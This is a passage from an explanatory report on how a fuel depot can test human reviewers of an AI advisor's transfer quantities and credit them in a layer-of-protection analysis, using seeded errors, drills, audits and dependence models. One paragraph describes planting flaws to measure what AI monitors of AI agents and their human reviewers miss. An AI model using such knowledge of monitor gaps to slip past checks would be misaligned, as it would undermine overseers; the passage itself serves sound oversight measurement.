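Chemical plants already have a way to test people who respond to alarms. Bridges and colleagues describe drills at three companies' plants, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator an index card naming an alarm and the maximum allowable response time. Operators passed only if they carried out the right response within that time. The drills took 10 to 15 minutes each and were run on all shifts, most with little warning. Staff resisted them at first but came to value them, partly because the drills reminded everyone nearby what to do.

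The published results cover 12 response tasks, such as dealing with a loss of acid flow or a high level in an ammonia column. Each task had 5 to 12 tests, 98 in total, and nobody failed any. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. The paper dates from 2026, but *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) had already reported the same results, so the drills are at least 15 years old.

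Bridges and colleagues list the average PFD for every task as 0, and use 0.1 in the LOPA. No failures in five tests is weak evidence for either number. If the true PFD is *p*, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the PFD at which that chance falls to 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the PFD |
|---|---|
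| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 98 | 3% |

Operators who failed 30% of the time would still pass five tests in a row about one time in six. None of the 12 tasks therefore demonstrates a PFD of 0.1 by itself, although the results are consistent with that value. One failure in 29 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 10% to about 15%, and bringing it back to 10% takes 46 tests in total with no further failures.

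Operators are under more stress in a real event than in a drill, so Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the observed error rate. If the tests recorded no errors, the doubled rate is still zero, so an analyst could double the upper bound on the error rate instead. Bringing the doubled bound down to 10% would take 59 error-free tests, compared with 29 without doubling.

### When results can be pooled

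The 3% bound assumes that all 98 drills test the same thing. Bridges and Clark allow pooling when the actions and the time available are similar and the tester picks both the operator and the alarm at random. They also want at least 30 tests in the sample. In their example, a plant has 20 operators and 130 alarms, or 2,600 combinations. If all the combinations are equivalent, 131 tests a year are enough, and these take about an hour of each operator's time. Eight failures, or four after allowing for stress, would invalidate the PFD of 0.1 for every response in the group. Eight in 131 is only 6%, but the limit has to be below 10% to leave room for chance.

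The 98 drills come from three companies with different equipment, so they are not obviously one group. A pooled bound also describes the average over all tasks, which can conceal poor performance on one of them. Pooling is easier to justify within a plant, because the sites reported that operators responded in the same way to different alarms. At the Malaysian plant, 60 drills on six tasks, all with a 15-minute limit, give an upper bound of 5%.

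At the depot, an analyst could pool the results of operators who check the same kind of quantity with the same form. Recommendations that name the wrong tank would need separate tests, because the operator uses different evidence to catch them.

A more serious limitation in applying the drills to a reviewer is that they did not test whether the operator would notice the alarm, because the card announced it. Bridges and Clark report that some of the plants' staff suggested making the drills more of a surprise and using simulators to include detection.

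A reviewer's main task is to notice the problem. If the depot ran a drill by handing an operator a card that reads "The AI has recommended 500 cubic metres for a tank with room for 300", it would learn whether the operator knows how to hold the transfer and whether the supervisor supports the decision. Both are worth testing, but even 98 passes would not show how often operators notice the excessive volume by themselves.

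### Planting errors in the queue

A site can test whether reviewers notice errors by placing recommendations it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, among the ordinary ones in the review queue. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, describes how to make seeded errors, and its procedure also suits human reviewers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and makes one known change.

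At the depot, an engineer might dip a tank, find room for 300 cubic metres, and change a correct recommendation of 250 to 500. The pump has to stay locked until the engineer has revealed the error and restored the right quantity, whether or not the operator caught it. Otherwise, if the operator misses the error, the test could cause the tank to overflow.

The errors planted in *Counting the Bandages* are good models because they look like ordinary mistakes. They included a figure from an earlier period, transposed digits and another company's figure. At the depot, the equivalent errors would be a quantity based on the level before the last delivery, 520 in place of 250, and a quantity calculated from another tank's level.

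Test errors need to be the kinds the AI actually makes, not just realistic ones. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, the reviewer missed about 10% of errors spread evenly across the cases but 45% of the AI's own errors, and the PFD is the 45% rate.

The best seeds are therefore mistakes the AI has made. The depot can find some by running the AI on old deliveries and comparing its quantities with the space that was available. If one quantity in 200 is dangerous, finding 29 would take about 5,800 deliveries, or 29 years of the depot's records. The supplier or other depots would therefore have to provide most of the mistakes, and the engineer would have to adapt them to local tanks.

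Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that testing with seeded errors measures detection of only the kinds seeded. Suppose 30% of the AI's dangerous quantities arise because part of an earlier delivery is still in the pipeline, and none of the seeded errors are of this kind. A reviewer who misses all the pipeline errors could catch every seeded error and still have a PFD of 0.3.

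The result of a seeded test also depends on where the flaws are planted. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) discusses companies where AI monitors check the work of AI agents and pass possible problems to people. It proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting the share that neither the monitors nor the people catch. Planting them directly in the human queue would leave out everything the monitors fail to pass on. The paper reports that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors pass on.

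#### Counting unnecessary objections

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error. Gan and Gan therefore also score false alarms, which are objections to correct recommendations, and combine the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct cases rejected)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct quantities has a *d′* of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. A reviewer who catches 90% but rejects half of the correct quantities has a *d′* of 1.28. Both have a PFD of 0.1. But the second would delay about 100 safe transfers a year at the depot, and managers would probably not tolerate that for long.

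Gan and Gan estimate that, in their example, a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases measures *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. A test of that size can distinguish reviewers who catch half the errors from those who catch 90%, but it can easily miss a small decline between tests.

They also recommend testing the same people with and without their usual automated help. For the depot, that means hiding the AI's quantity in some tests. If operators find the right limit when the quantity is hidden but approve the wrong one when it is shown, they are deferring to the AI, and more practice with the dipstick will not help much.

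### What airport security has learned

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The airport's average detection rate was 88%, an apparent PFD of 0.12.

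The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, some because the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others because it lay where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how well screeners would find real threats. For example, if screeners caught all of the unrealistic images, they caught only about 82% of the rest, which is a PFD of 0.18.

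The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on inserted images also do better on a separate certification test. A depot could likewise rely on its seeded errors more for identifying an operator who needs training than for calculating an exact PFD.

Realism also depended on the setting. Screeners found fault with 65% of the images showing the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those showing it inside a bag. At the depot, an error of 500 cubic metres is believable for a tank that often takes deliveries of that size, but would reveal the test if used for a small tank that never takes more than 100.

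#### Tests that change the reviewer

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so airports insert threat images partly to make threats less rare. If the depot seeded one error a month, its operators would face about 13 dangerous quantities in 212 instead of one in 200. This would probably make them more alert, but only while the seeding continued, so a PFD measured during a one-month campaign would not hold for the rest of the year.

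Knowing about a particular test can also change reviewers' behaviour. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing ordinary conditions with an announced audit. If the depot's operators caught 95% of seeded errors after an announcement and 70% without one, the PFD for ordinary work would be 0.3. The 95% result would still be useful, because it would show that the operators have the skill but don't always use it in ordinary work.

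The people who run the tests can also distort the results. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through airport checkpoints with prohibited items. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in its testimony *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016) that an independent contractor's tests gave different results, which indicated that the TSA's own data probably overstated how well its screeners performed.

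The TSA then had headquarters staff and airport staff run the same tests so it could compare them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined about 15,600 of these tests and found that the TSA still could not ensure the quality of the results. The depot should therefore have someone from outside the shift run at least some of its tests, without telling the supervisor when.

### Auditing the reviewer and the AI together

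Seeded errors show what a reviewer misses, but they do not show which errors the AI and the reviewer share in ordinary work. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit to measure this in hospitals. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the AI's answer, and a fixed version of the AI receives the same information. Evaluators then score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Their worked example has 1,000 cases:

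| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The AI might have helped in the 80 cases where only the clinician was wrong. In the 60 where only the AI was wrong, its recommendation could lead the clinician to abandon the right answer. Neither would catch the 15 shared errors.

The clinician was wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). Both were actually wrong in 1.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), about 2.1 times the rate expected under independence.

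An analyst can also use the table to estimate a PFD. The clinician was also wrong in 15 of the 75 cases the AI got wrong, or 20%, which gives a credit of five before accounting for any deference to the AI. Using the clinician's overall error rate of 9.5% would have given a credit of more than ten. Because the estimate comes from only 75 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 30%.

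Amoei and colleagues want the site to repeat the audit with clinicians using the AI, because the first round cannot show how often clinicians abandon a correct answer.

#### Why independent pairs usually fail

The audit also needs a pass mark. As an example, Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting the AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, which here is 0.86%. If the confidence interval includes this threshold, the result is inconclusive, and the site must examine more cases or restrict how it uses the AI.

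By their calculation, a clinician and an AI whose errors really are independent would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. Such a pair would average about seven shared errors, and the threshold is between eight and nine. But to pass, the whole confidence interval must fall below the threshold, which requires the audit to find no more than two shared errors. With 20,000 cases, the pair would average about 143 shared errors and could pass with up to about 145, so it would pass 60% of the time.

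Failing to pass therefore does not prove that the errors are dependent. In a small audit, it usually means there were too few cases to tell. Refusing credit is then still consistent with HSE's rule about doubtful claims, but the site should not conclude that its reviewer is poor.

The depot could never run an audit this large on ordinary transfers. It would take five years to make a thousand transfers, about five of which would involve dangerous quantities, and a century to make twenty thousand.

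But the depot does not need to prove independence if it measures how often its operators miss the AI's dangerous quantities. It can do this by collecting the AI's errors and testing operators on them, mixed with correct recommendations. If operators caught all 29 errors in a test, the upper bound on the PFD would be 10%, even if operators tended to make mistakes in the same cases as the AI. The estimate would depend on how well the collected errors represented future ones.

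### Records to keep

For each transfer, the depot should record the version of the AI, the data it used, and the quantity it first recommended. It should also record when the tank was dipped, the operator's own figure, and the final decision, with timestamps that show their order. After the transfer, the depot should add the measured tank level. Without it, nobody can tell whether an approved quantity was correct or merely did no harm because the trip worked.

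Each test record should include the kind of error the tester planted, how much warning the operator had, who ran the test and what happened. Bridges and Clark want sites to file the results both by action and by worker. If a site tests only a sample, they recommend checking every quarter that it isn't testing the same operator on the same response too often.

Failures have to stay in the record even after retraining. If a depot retested everyone who missed an error and kept only the second result, its PFD would look close to zero. A site also has to act on what it finds. After 2015, TSA inspectors submitted nine security weaknesses to a formal process for fixing them, and according to GAO, the process had formally resolved none by September 2018. In an earlier review, GAO found that some airports' results on inserted images never reached the national database because software was incompatible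 and results weren't uploaded automatically.

### Signs that the review is getting worse

A review can deteriorate for months before an accident reveals it. Ghanem lists indicators that a site can monitor in the meantime, and Amoei and colleagues add another, a rising rate of shared errors. The table adapts these indicators to the depot.

| Sign | Possible cause | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
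| Operators catch fewer seeded errors | Less skill or attention | Harder seeds, or chance if there are few tests |
| Reviews take less time than a dip | Operators skip the dip | Somebody else took the dip earlier |
| Operators enter their figure after seeing the AI's | They no longer judge first | The form allows late entries |
| The dip always matches the gauge exactly | Operators copy the gauge | Both readings are rounded |
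| The operator and the AI are wrong together more often | The AI's remaining errors are harder to catch | Too few cases to tell |

A record of whether operators look at the evidence may give the earliest warning that review is failing, because an operator who never dips the tank cannot find a stuck gauge. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the error, so its misses came from not looking. People can still misread evidence they check, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did.

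Reviewers' speed and confidence are poor indicators, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found.

#### The override rate

Managers often look at how many recommendations reviewers reject because the number is easy to collect, but a low rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are checking properly. The depot's AI is dangerously wrong once in 200 transfers, so a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.5% of its quantities. About 37% of years would have no dangerous quantity, and in those years the perfect reviewer would have the same record as one who approved everything without looking.

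Ghanem compares the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, a comparison that is useful over longer periods. The chance that the AI recommends no dangerous quantity in five years is below 1%, so an operator who has rejected none of the 1,000 transfers in that time has almost certainly missed something. A high override rate doesn't prove that the operator catches dangerous quantities either, because an operator could reject ten safe quantities a year and still approve the one that would overflow the tank.

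#### Keeping reviewers in practice

If the signs point to a loss of skill, the rules for US nuclear reactor operators are a possible model. As Gan and Gan describe them, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and everyone takes an operating test each year. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check automated work, but they would base the minimum practice on the detection rate the site needs instead of on hours.

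At the depot, each operator could calculate a set number of quantities a month without the AI and take an annual test on cases with known answers. An operator who fails the test could work with a colleague for a while.

### When a model update voids the evidence

Bridges and colleagues typically audit the evidence for a human response after one year and then every five years. That schedule may suit a compressor alarm, which will probably work the same way in five years, but it may be too infrequent for an AI model, which the supplier can replace in an afternoon.

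Ghanem would measure independence again after every change of model, supplier or fine-tuning. Amoei and colleagues call for a new audit after any material version change. Retesting is needed because a new model may make different errors, and the reviewer's PFD applies only to the errors in the test. Evidence that operators can hold a transfer remains valid unless the update also changed the screen or the controls.

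| Change | What the depot should test again |
|---|---|
| New or retrained AI model | The AI's error rate and how many of its errors operators miss |
| New gauge or data source | Which false readings could mislead both the AI and the operator |
| New screen, summary or form | How many errors operators miss with the AI's output in view |
| New operator | That operator's drills and seeded errors |
| More work on each shift | Review times and missed errors at the busiest times |

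An update that only removes errors can still invalidate the PFD, because operators may miss a larger share of the errors that remain, as in the earlier examples of an improved AI.

When the model changes often, slow testing gives too little evidence about how well operators review each version. If the supplier changed the model every three months and the depot seeded one error a month, operators would face only three tests per version, and passing all three would still leave an upper bound of 63% on their miss rate. The depot would have to run each new version on past deliveries before using it, collect the dangerous quantities it recommended and test the operators on a batch of them. It should keep some of these cases secret and replace them regularly, as Ghanem advises for any test set, because operators will remember the ones they have seen.

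All of this depends on the depot knowing when the model changes. The contract should require the supplier to notify the depot of every update and let it keep using the old version while it tests the new one. If the supplier refuses, the depot cannot show that last year's PFD still applies.

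## Deciding how much credit the review deserves

After the depot tests its operators, the analyst must enter a single PFD for the review in the LOPA. Engineering guidance limits how low that PFD can be, however well the operators did, and anything the reviewer still shares with the AI advisor raises it.

### The most a person can earn

HSE accepts a PFD no lower than 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm unless the site has built the whole function to IEC 61511. The limit applies to the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together, so an operator who makes only one mistake in 100 alarms still earns a credit of ten rather than 100.

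A site that wants to claim more credit has to make the operator part of a safety instrumented function (SIF). Engineers grade these functions by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.1 down to 0.01, and SIL 2 covers 0.01 down to 0.001. A person can be part of a SIL 1 function, and *The use of an Operator as a SIL1 component* (Derbyshire, 2023) reviews a tool for judging whether the conditions at a fuel tank justify it. HSE wants a specialist to estimate the operator's chance of error in noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and acting. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, likewise requires in its definition of a *Safety Related Alarm* that the PFD cover the whole function, including the operator. HSE also supports EEMUA's advice against claiming SIL 2 for a function that includes an operator's response.

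HSE has not always been this strict. Its general guidance on control systems gives 0.1 as the typical failure probability for an operator and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. But *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which HSE updated in 2020, classifies any alarm function with a PFD below 0.1 as a safety instrumented system and gives precedence to guidance written for fuel tanks like Buncefield's. A fuel depot should therefore use the stricter limit.

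HSE wrote these limits for people who respond to alarms. The depot's reviewer gets no alarm, so a PFD below 0.1 for the review would be difficult to defend.

Bridges and colleagues also give no credit for a PFD above 0.1, so in their version of LOPA a person's review either reduces the calculated accident frequency tenfold or doesn't reduce it at all. Raising a review's PFD from 0.09 to 0.11 would remove the whole reduction. HSE, however, lets an analyst use a PFD higher than 0.1 if, for example, operators are short of time.

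McLeod (2016), in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies*, reads IEC 61511 as requiring every protection layer to reduce risk at least a hundredfold. On that reading, no human response outside a SIF could count as a layer. HSE accepts layers that reduce risk tenfold, as do Bridges and colleagues, so they evidently read the standard differently.

### How dependence raises the PFD

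HSE's table of cross-checks ranks dependence from low to complete but has no numbers. The numbers usually come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence between one task and the next. Swain and Guttmann (1980) developed THERP in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* to estimate how often people make mistakes in nuclear plants.

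Let *N* be the base error rate, the chance that the reviewer would miss a dangerous recommendation if the reviewer's errors were independent of the AI's. The table gives the PFD at each level.

| Dependence | PFD | If *N* = 0.1 | If *N* = 0.05 | If *N* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0975 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
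| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows what happens with a reviewer who never makes an independent mistake. Under moderate dependence, even this reviewer has a PFD of 1/7, or 0.143, so a moderately dependent review can never reach 0.1. Under low dependence it can, but only if:

(1 + 19*N*) / 20 ≤ 0.1

1 + 19*N* ≤ 2

*N* ≤ 1/19, or about 0.053

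The reviewer must therefore miss no more than about 5% of dangerous recommendations before any adjustment for dependence. A 10% miss rate is good enough only if dependence is zero.

At the depot, the review can qualify for credit only if the reviewer works out the tank's free space before seeing the AI's quantity, so only arrangements that require this are worth testing. If a colleague dips the tank without knowing the AI's quantity but the reviewer has already seen it, dependence is moderate, as shown in the earlier table, and that is too high for any credit.

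#### Where the percentages come from

All five formulas are versions of one, as Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show:

PFD = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 5% at the low level, 14.3% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for shared data, with *a* replacing *s*, the share of dangerous recommendations that come from false data the reviewer also uses. In both formulas, the reviewer is certain to miss some of the AI's errors and has an ordinary chance of catching the rest.

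Swain and Guttmann were describing people, so using THERP for an AI and its reviewer is an analogy. Analysts choose a THERP level partly by how close together two tasks are in time and place. This makes sense for two operators on one shift, who may be equally tired or trust each other too much. An AI does not get tired, and even if it runs in another country, it and the reviewer could both rely on the same stuck gauge. The form of the equation still applies, because it describes any partly shared failure, but the percentages may not apply.

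Little evidence supports the percentages, even when they are applied to people. Yang and Park say that Swain and Guttmann assumed the values without a documented basis and recommended revising them when data became available, but that analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years.

Yang and Park tried to measure the dependence between failures in pairs of actions. They used records of students starting up a simulated nuclear reactor to see how often someone who failed the first action also failed the second. In one pair, five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second. If the second action had a base error rate of 0.001, the degree of dependence was about 20%. That was the lowest of their eight published estimates. Five were about 50% or more, including two at 100%.

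If 20% were the minimum dependence, no reviewer would qualify, because even a perfect one would have a PFD of 0.2. But these early results probably overstate dependence. Every published pair had at least one student who failed both actions, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero. Yang and Park also took the base error rate of 0.001 from another method, although students failed the first action of a pair 6% to 33% of the time. If the base rate in the example were 0.1, the same results would give a dependence of about 11%, which is still more than double THERP's value for low dependence.

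They also found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower between actions that used different parts of the display. It was about 28 points higher when the two actions called for different kinds of thinking, perhaps because the actions were successive stages of one task. Recommending a quantity and approving it are also stages of one task, so the depot shouldn't assume that giving the reviewer a different job makes their errors independent.

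*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes a newer US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method that avoids fixed levels. The analyst asks how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second. At the depot, a wrong recommendation puts a false figure in the reviewer's mind and may leave less time for the dip. The analyst estimates the probability that each effect will cause a failure and combines it with the reviewer's error rate. With an error rate of 0.1 and one effect of 0.2, the PFD is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28, the same as in the earlier calculation of deference. This method was also made for human errors, but its central question suits an AI better than THERP's levels do because the analyst has to name what connects the two failures.

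### The depot's final calculation

The depot's original review had a PFD of 0.57, because the reviewer relied on the same faulty gauge as the AI in 40% of the dangerous cases and missed 28% of the others. This is far above 0.1, so the review gets no credit in the LOPA, and the accident frequency is 0.001 a year, ten times the target.

In the redesigned review, the operator dips the tank, records a limit before seeing the AI's quantity, and must keep to the lower figure. Somebody else enters the data that the AI uses, so the operator cannot have caused the error. The one thing the operator and the AI still share is the table of tank capacities. Suppose an engineer has audited this table and can justify a claim that wrong entries cause no more than 5% of the dangerous recommendations. In 59 unannounced tests with the AI's own past errors, the operators missed none. The 95% upper bound on their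 PFD is therefore 0.05, and the analyst uses that bound instead of zero:

PFD = 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.0975

The analyst rounds this up to the limit of 0.1 and gives the review a credit of ten:

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 accidents a year, which meets the target

The review passes, but almost any unfavorable finding would make it fail. With one miss in the 59 tests, the upper bound would be about 0.078 and the total PFD 0.124. The depot would then need 93 tests in all, with no second miss, to bring the upper bound back to 0.05. Even with no misses, the total PFD would be 0.145 if the capacity table caused 10% of the dangerous recommendations instead of 5%.

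Bridges and colleagues double the error rate from drills to allow for stress. The depot has a reasonable case for not doing so, because nothing is flowing during the review and the tests look like ordinary work. But if operators often review quantities while a pipeline company is waiting and complaining, the analyst should double the 0.05, which gives a total of 0.145. Passing would then require 119 tests without a miss.

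The result also applies only to quantities that are too high. The missed stops in the earlier example would still put the depot at twice its target.

#### Counting each kind of dependence once

An analyst who had just calculated 0.0975 might notice that THERP recommends an adjustment for low dependence and apply it:

(1 + 19 × 0.0975) / 20 = 0.143

The review would then fail, but only because the analyst had counted the dependence twice. The 0.0975 already includes the 5% for the capacity table, which happens to be the same percentage THERP uses for low dependence. A site can use THERP instead of measuring what the reviewer and the AI share when it has only an estimate of how the reviewer performs alone.

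Whether the analyst should add anything to a test result depends on how the site ran the test:

| How the site ran the tests | What the result already includes | What the analyst should not add |
|---|---|---|
| With errors the AI had really made | Cases that are hard for both | The coincident-failure ratio |
| With the AI's quantity shown as in normal work | Deference to the AI | The chance that the AI overrides a correct judgement |
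| With false data as common as in real errors | Shared inputs | The share *s* |

The depot's tests had the first two features but not the third, because the engineer planted only errors that a dip could reveal. So the analyst was right to add the 5%. If the tests had used random errors and hidden the AI's quantity, the same 59 passes would have been much weaker evidence, and all three adjustments would have been necessary.

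### How cautious to be

Engineers who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about whether to credit the depot's review.

#### No credit by default

Some companies refuse to count any control that depends on a person, according to McLeod. HSE does not go that far, but Chambers lists several circumstances in which HSE would reject a claim for credit, including when the operator relies on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on their time. The second circumstance would exclude many reviewers, such as one with 60 other requests waiting.

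The case for refusing credit is particularly strong for reviews of AI recommendations, because people in experiments often accepted half or more of an AI's errors, and each new version of the model needs new tests. Wrongly giving credit is also much worse than wrongly refusing it. A depot that wrongly refuses credit buys protection it did not need, but if it wrongly gives credit, petrol could overflow and explode ten times as often as the worksheet shows.

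The extra protection may not be expensive. Bridges and colleagues list typical PFDs and costs for engineered ways to stop human errors. One is a captive key, which a worker can free to operate one valve only after putting another valve in a safe position. They give it a PFD of 0.01 and a cost of $500 to $1,000. The depot's nearest equivalent is the fixed limit described earlier. Bridges and colleagues call this kind of device an instrumented permissive and give it a PFD of 0.1 to 0.01. If the limit had a PFD of 0.01 and covered 95% of the dangerous quantities, it would reduce the accident frequency to 0.00006 a year without any credit for the operator. The published PFDs and costs are a consultancy's general figures, and the price of a key does not include the sensor, installation and testing that a petrol tank would need.

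Giving the review no credit has drawbacks of its own. A manager who sees that the review gets no credit may stop paying for the dip, although even an imperfect review catches some errors. McLeod also argues that operations usually go well because people adapt to the unexpected, and a rule that treats people only as a source of error leaves this out.

#### Tenfold credit for a tested reviewer

Bridges and colleagues reply that instruments also fail, and that valves still receive credit even though they sometimes stick. Companies can test people, as they do valves. People also have an advantage over an automatic trip, because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

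This position requires more evidence than it may seem to. Many companies found the testing so difficult that *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) calls it a "show stopper". Bridges and colleagues also think that, even with excellent training, procedures and equipment, a person will fail to diagnose and respond to a critical alarm about one time in ten, or slightly less often. A PFD of 0.1 is therefore close to the best a site can expect, and a site with average conditions should not assume it.

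The argument from valves is most convincing for a response that starts with an alarm and follows written steps. It is less convincing for a reviewer, who has to notice the problem first. But the depot's redesigned review is about as close to a written alarm response as a review can get, because it consists of a measurement, a subtraction and a comparison.

#### Partial credit from a fault tree

Many reviews reduce risk, but not by enough to earn a credit of ten. If the depot added a separate dip but still showed the AI's quantity first, the PFD would be 0.28. LOPA as Bridges and colleagues practise it gives this review no credit, so the accident frequency stays at 0.001 a year. Using the measured PFD lowers the frequency to 0.00028 a year, so the depot needs to reduce the risk by a further factor of 2.8 rather than ten.

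The detailed version of HSE's method allows partial credit, and Chambers notes that analysts can build a separate fault tree and use its result in the LOPA. In a fault tree, a shared gauge appears as one event that affects several safeguards, so the analyst doesn't have to treat them as independent.

A fault tree can also show that the risk is higher than the LOPA suggests. Suppose the technician who calibrates the depot's gauge also calibrates the trip's sensor. In 5% of the cases where the gauge causes a dangerous recommendation, the technician has made the same mistake on both. In the original review, with its PFD of 0.57, the two branches of the tree would be:

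False gauge readings: 0.4 × 1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.0024 a year

The AI's other errors: 0.6 × 0.28 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00017 a year

The total is about 0.0025 accidents a year, 25 times the target. Multiplying the review's PFD by the trip's would have given 0.00057. The review's partial credit affects the total much less than having one technician calibrate both instruments, and the depot would do best to have different people calibrate them.

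Partial credit encourages people to trust uncertain numbers. An analyst who needs a factor of three can usually find assumptions that produce one. Chambers warns that concentrating on estimates of human reliability can distract engineers from preventing human errors.

An analyst should start by giving the review no credit, because untested reviewers have done badly in experiments. A credit of ten is reasonable for a narrow, repeatable check after tests like the depot's. Fault trees are most useful for finding what to fix, and an analyst should rely on one for a final claim only if somewhat worse assumptions would lead to the same decision.

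### Whether the arithmetic suits complex systems

Some safety researchers object to the whole calculation. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents in complex systems can happen when no part has failed. At the depot, the AI could recommend a safe quantity and the operator could correctly approve it. If another control room then followed its own procedure and sent petrol from a second pipeline into the same tank, the tank could overflow even though everyone had done their job. A PFD for the reviewer doesn't cover this kind of accident, because the recommendation they approved contained no error.

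Leveson also argued that safeguards that look separate can decline together. When toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the refrigeration was off, the flare was out of service and other defences were inadequate. The plant had been cutting costs, which affected all of these defences. Multiplying their individual failure probabilities would have ignored this shared cause and made the combined failure seem almost impossible.

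Engineers who work with LOPA share some of these worries. Chambers calls the method "not well suited to complex systems" because significant dependence violates its assumptions. McLeod points out that bonuses for fast work, or managers who put production first, can defeat several human controls at once, even if different people perform them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the energy company Equinor, say they think proposals for managing AI risk rely too much on people as the last barrier. They also note that, unlike ordinary software, some AI models keep changing after a company has approved their performance.

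LOPA's users can reply that they already accept its limits. Bridges and colleagues exclude unfamiliar faults, and HSE requires a more detailed study when layers share parts. These precautions work only if someone recognises the complexity in time, and at Bhopal and Buncefield the shared cause was easier to see afterwards.

A better reply is that a company still has to decide whether to buy another trip. From a list of dangerous interactions, it can learn what might go wrong, but not whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The two approaches can also work together. An analyst using Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), asks when each action would be unsafe, including approving a correct quantity. The analyst could discover the second pipeline this way and then add it to the LOPA as a separate scenario. Ringstad and colleagues similarly want companies to include AI, along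 with the human and organisational factors around it, in their existing management of safety barriers instead of starting again.

People still disagree about whether a rough number helps them decide or gives them false confidence. This matters less for the reviewer's credit than it might seem, because the objection can only justify claiming less credit. Someone who thinks multiplying PFDs misdescribes the depot has no reason to credit the review by multiplying the accident frequency by 0.1.

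### Why a legal duty of oversight gives no PFD

The law may require a company to provide human oversight, and its managers may assume that complying earns credit. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

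These are sensible conditions for a good review, but meeting them doesn't establish a detection rate. The depot could train its operators about automation bias, give them a stop button and record their authority to use it, and the operators could still approve every dangerous quantity because the gauge had stuck. A compliance inspector would check the design and the training, but the analyst needs to know how many of the AI's dangerous errors people miss.

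Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. The second check resembles a second protection layer, but under the same rule its value varies with what the two people share. Suppose each would miss 10% of false matches alone. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 1%. With THERP's high dependence, they would both miss 0.1 × 0.55, or 5.5%. If they always made the same mistakes, for example because both looked at the same blurred pictures, they would both miss 10%, and the second person would add nothing.

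The Act also uses "risk" differently. Ringstad and colleagues observe that its risk levels reflect threats to people's rights and society's values more than the threat of major accidents. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not petrol storage as such, so Article 14 may not cover the depot's AI even if that AI could cause an explosion.

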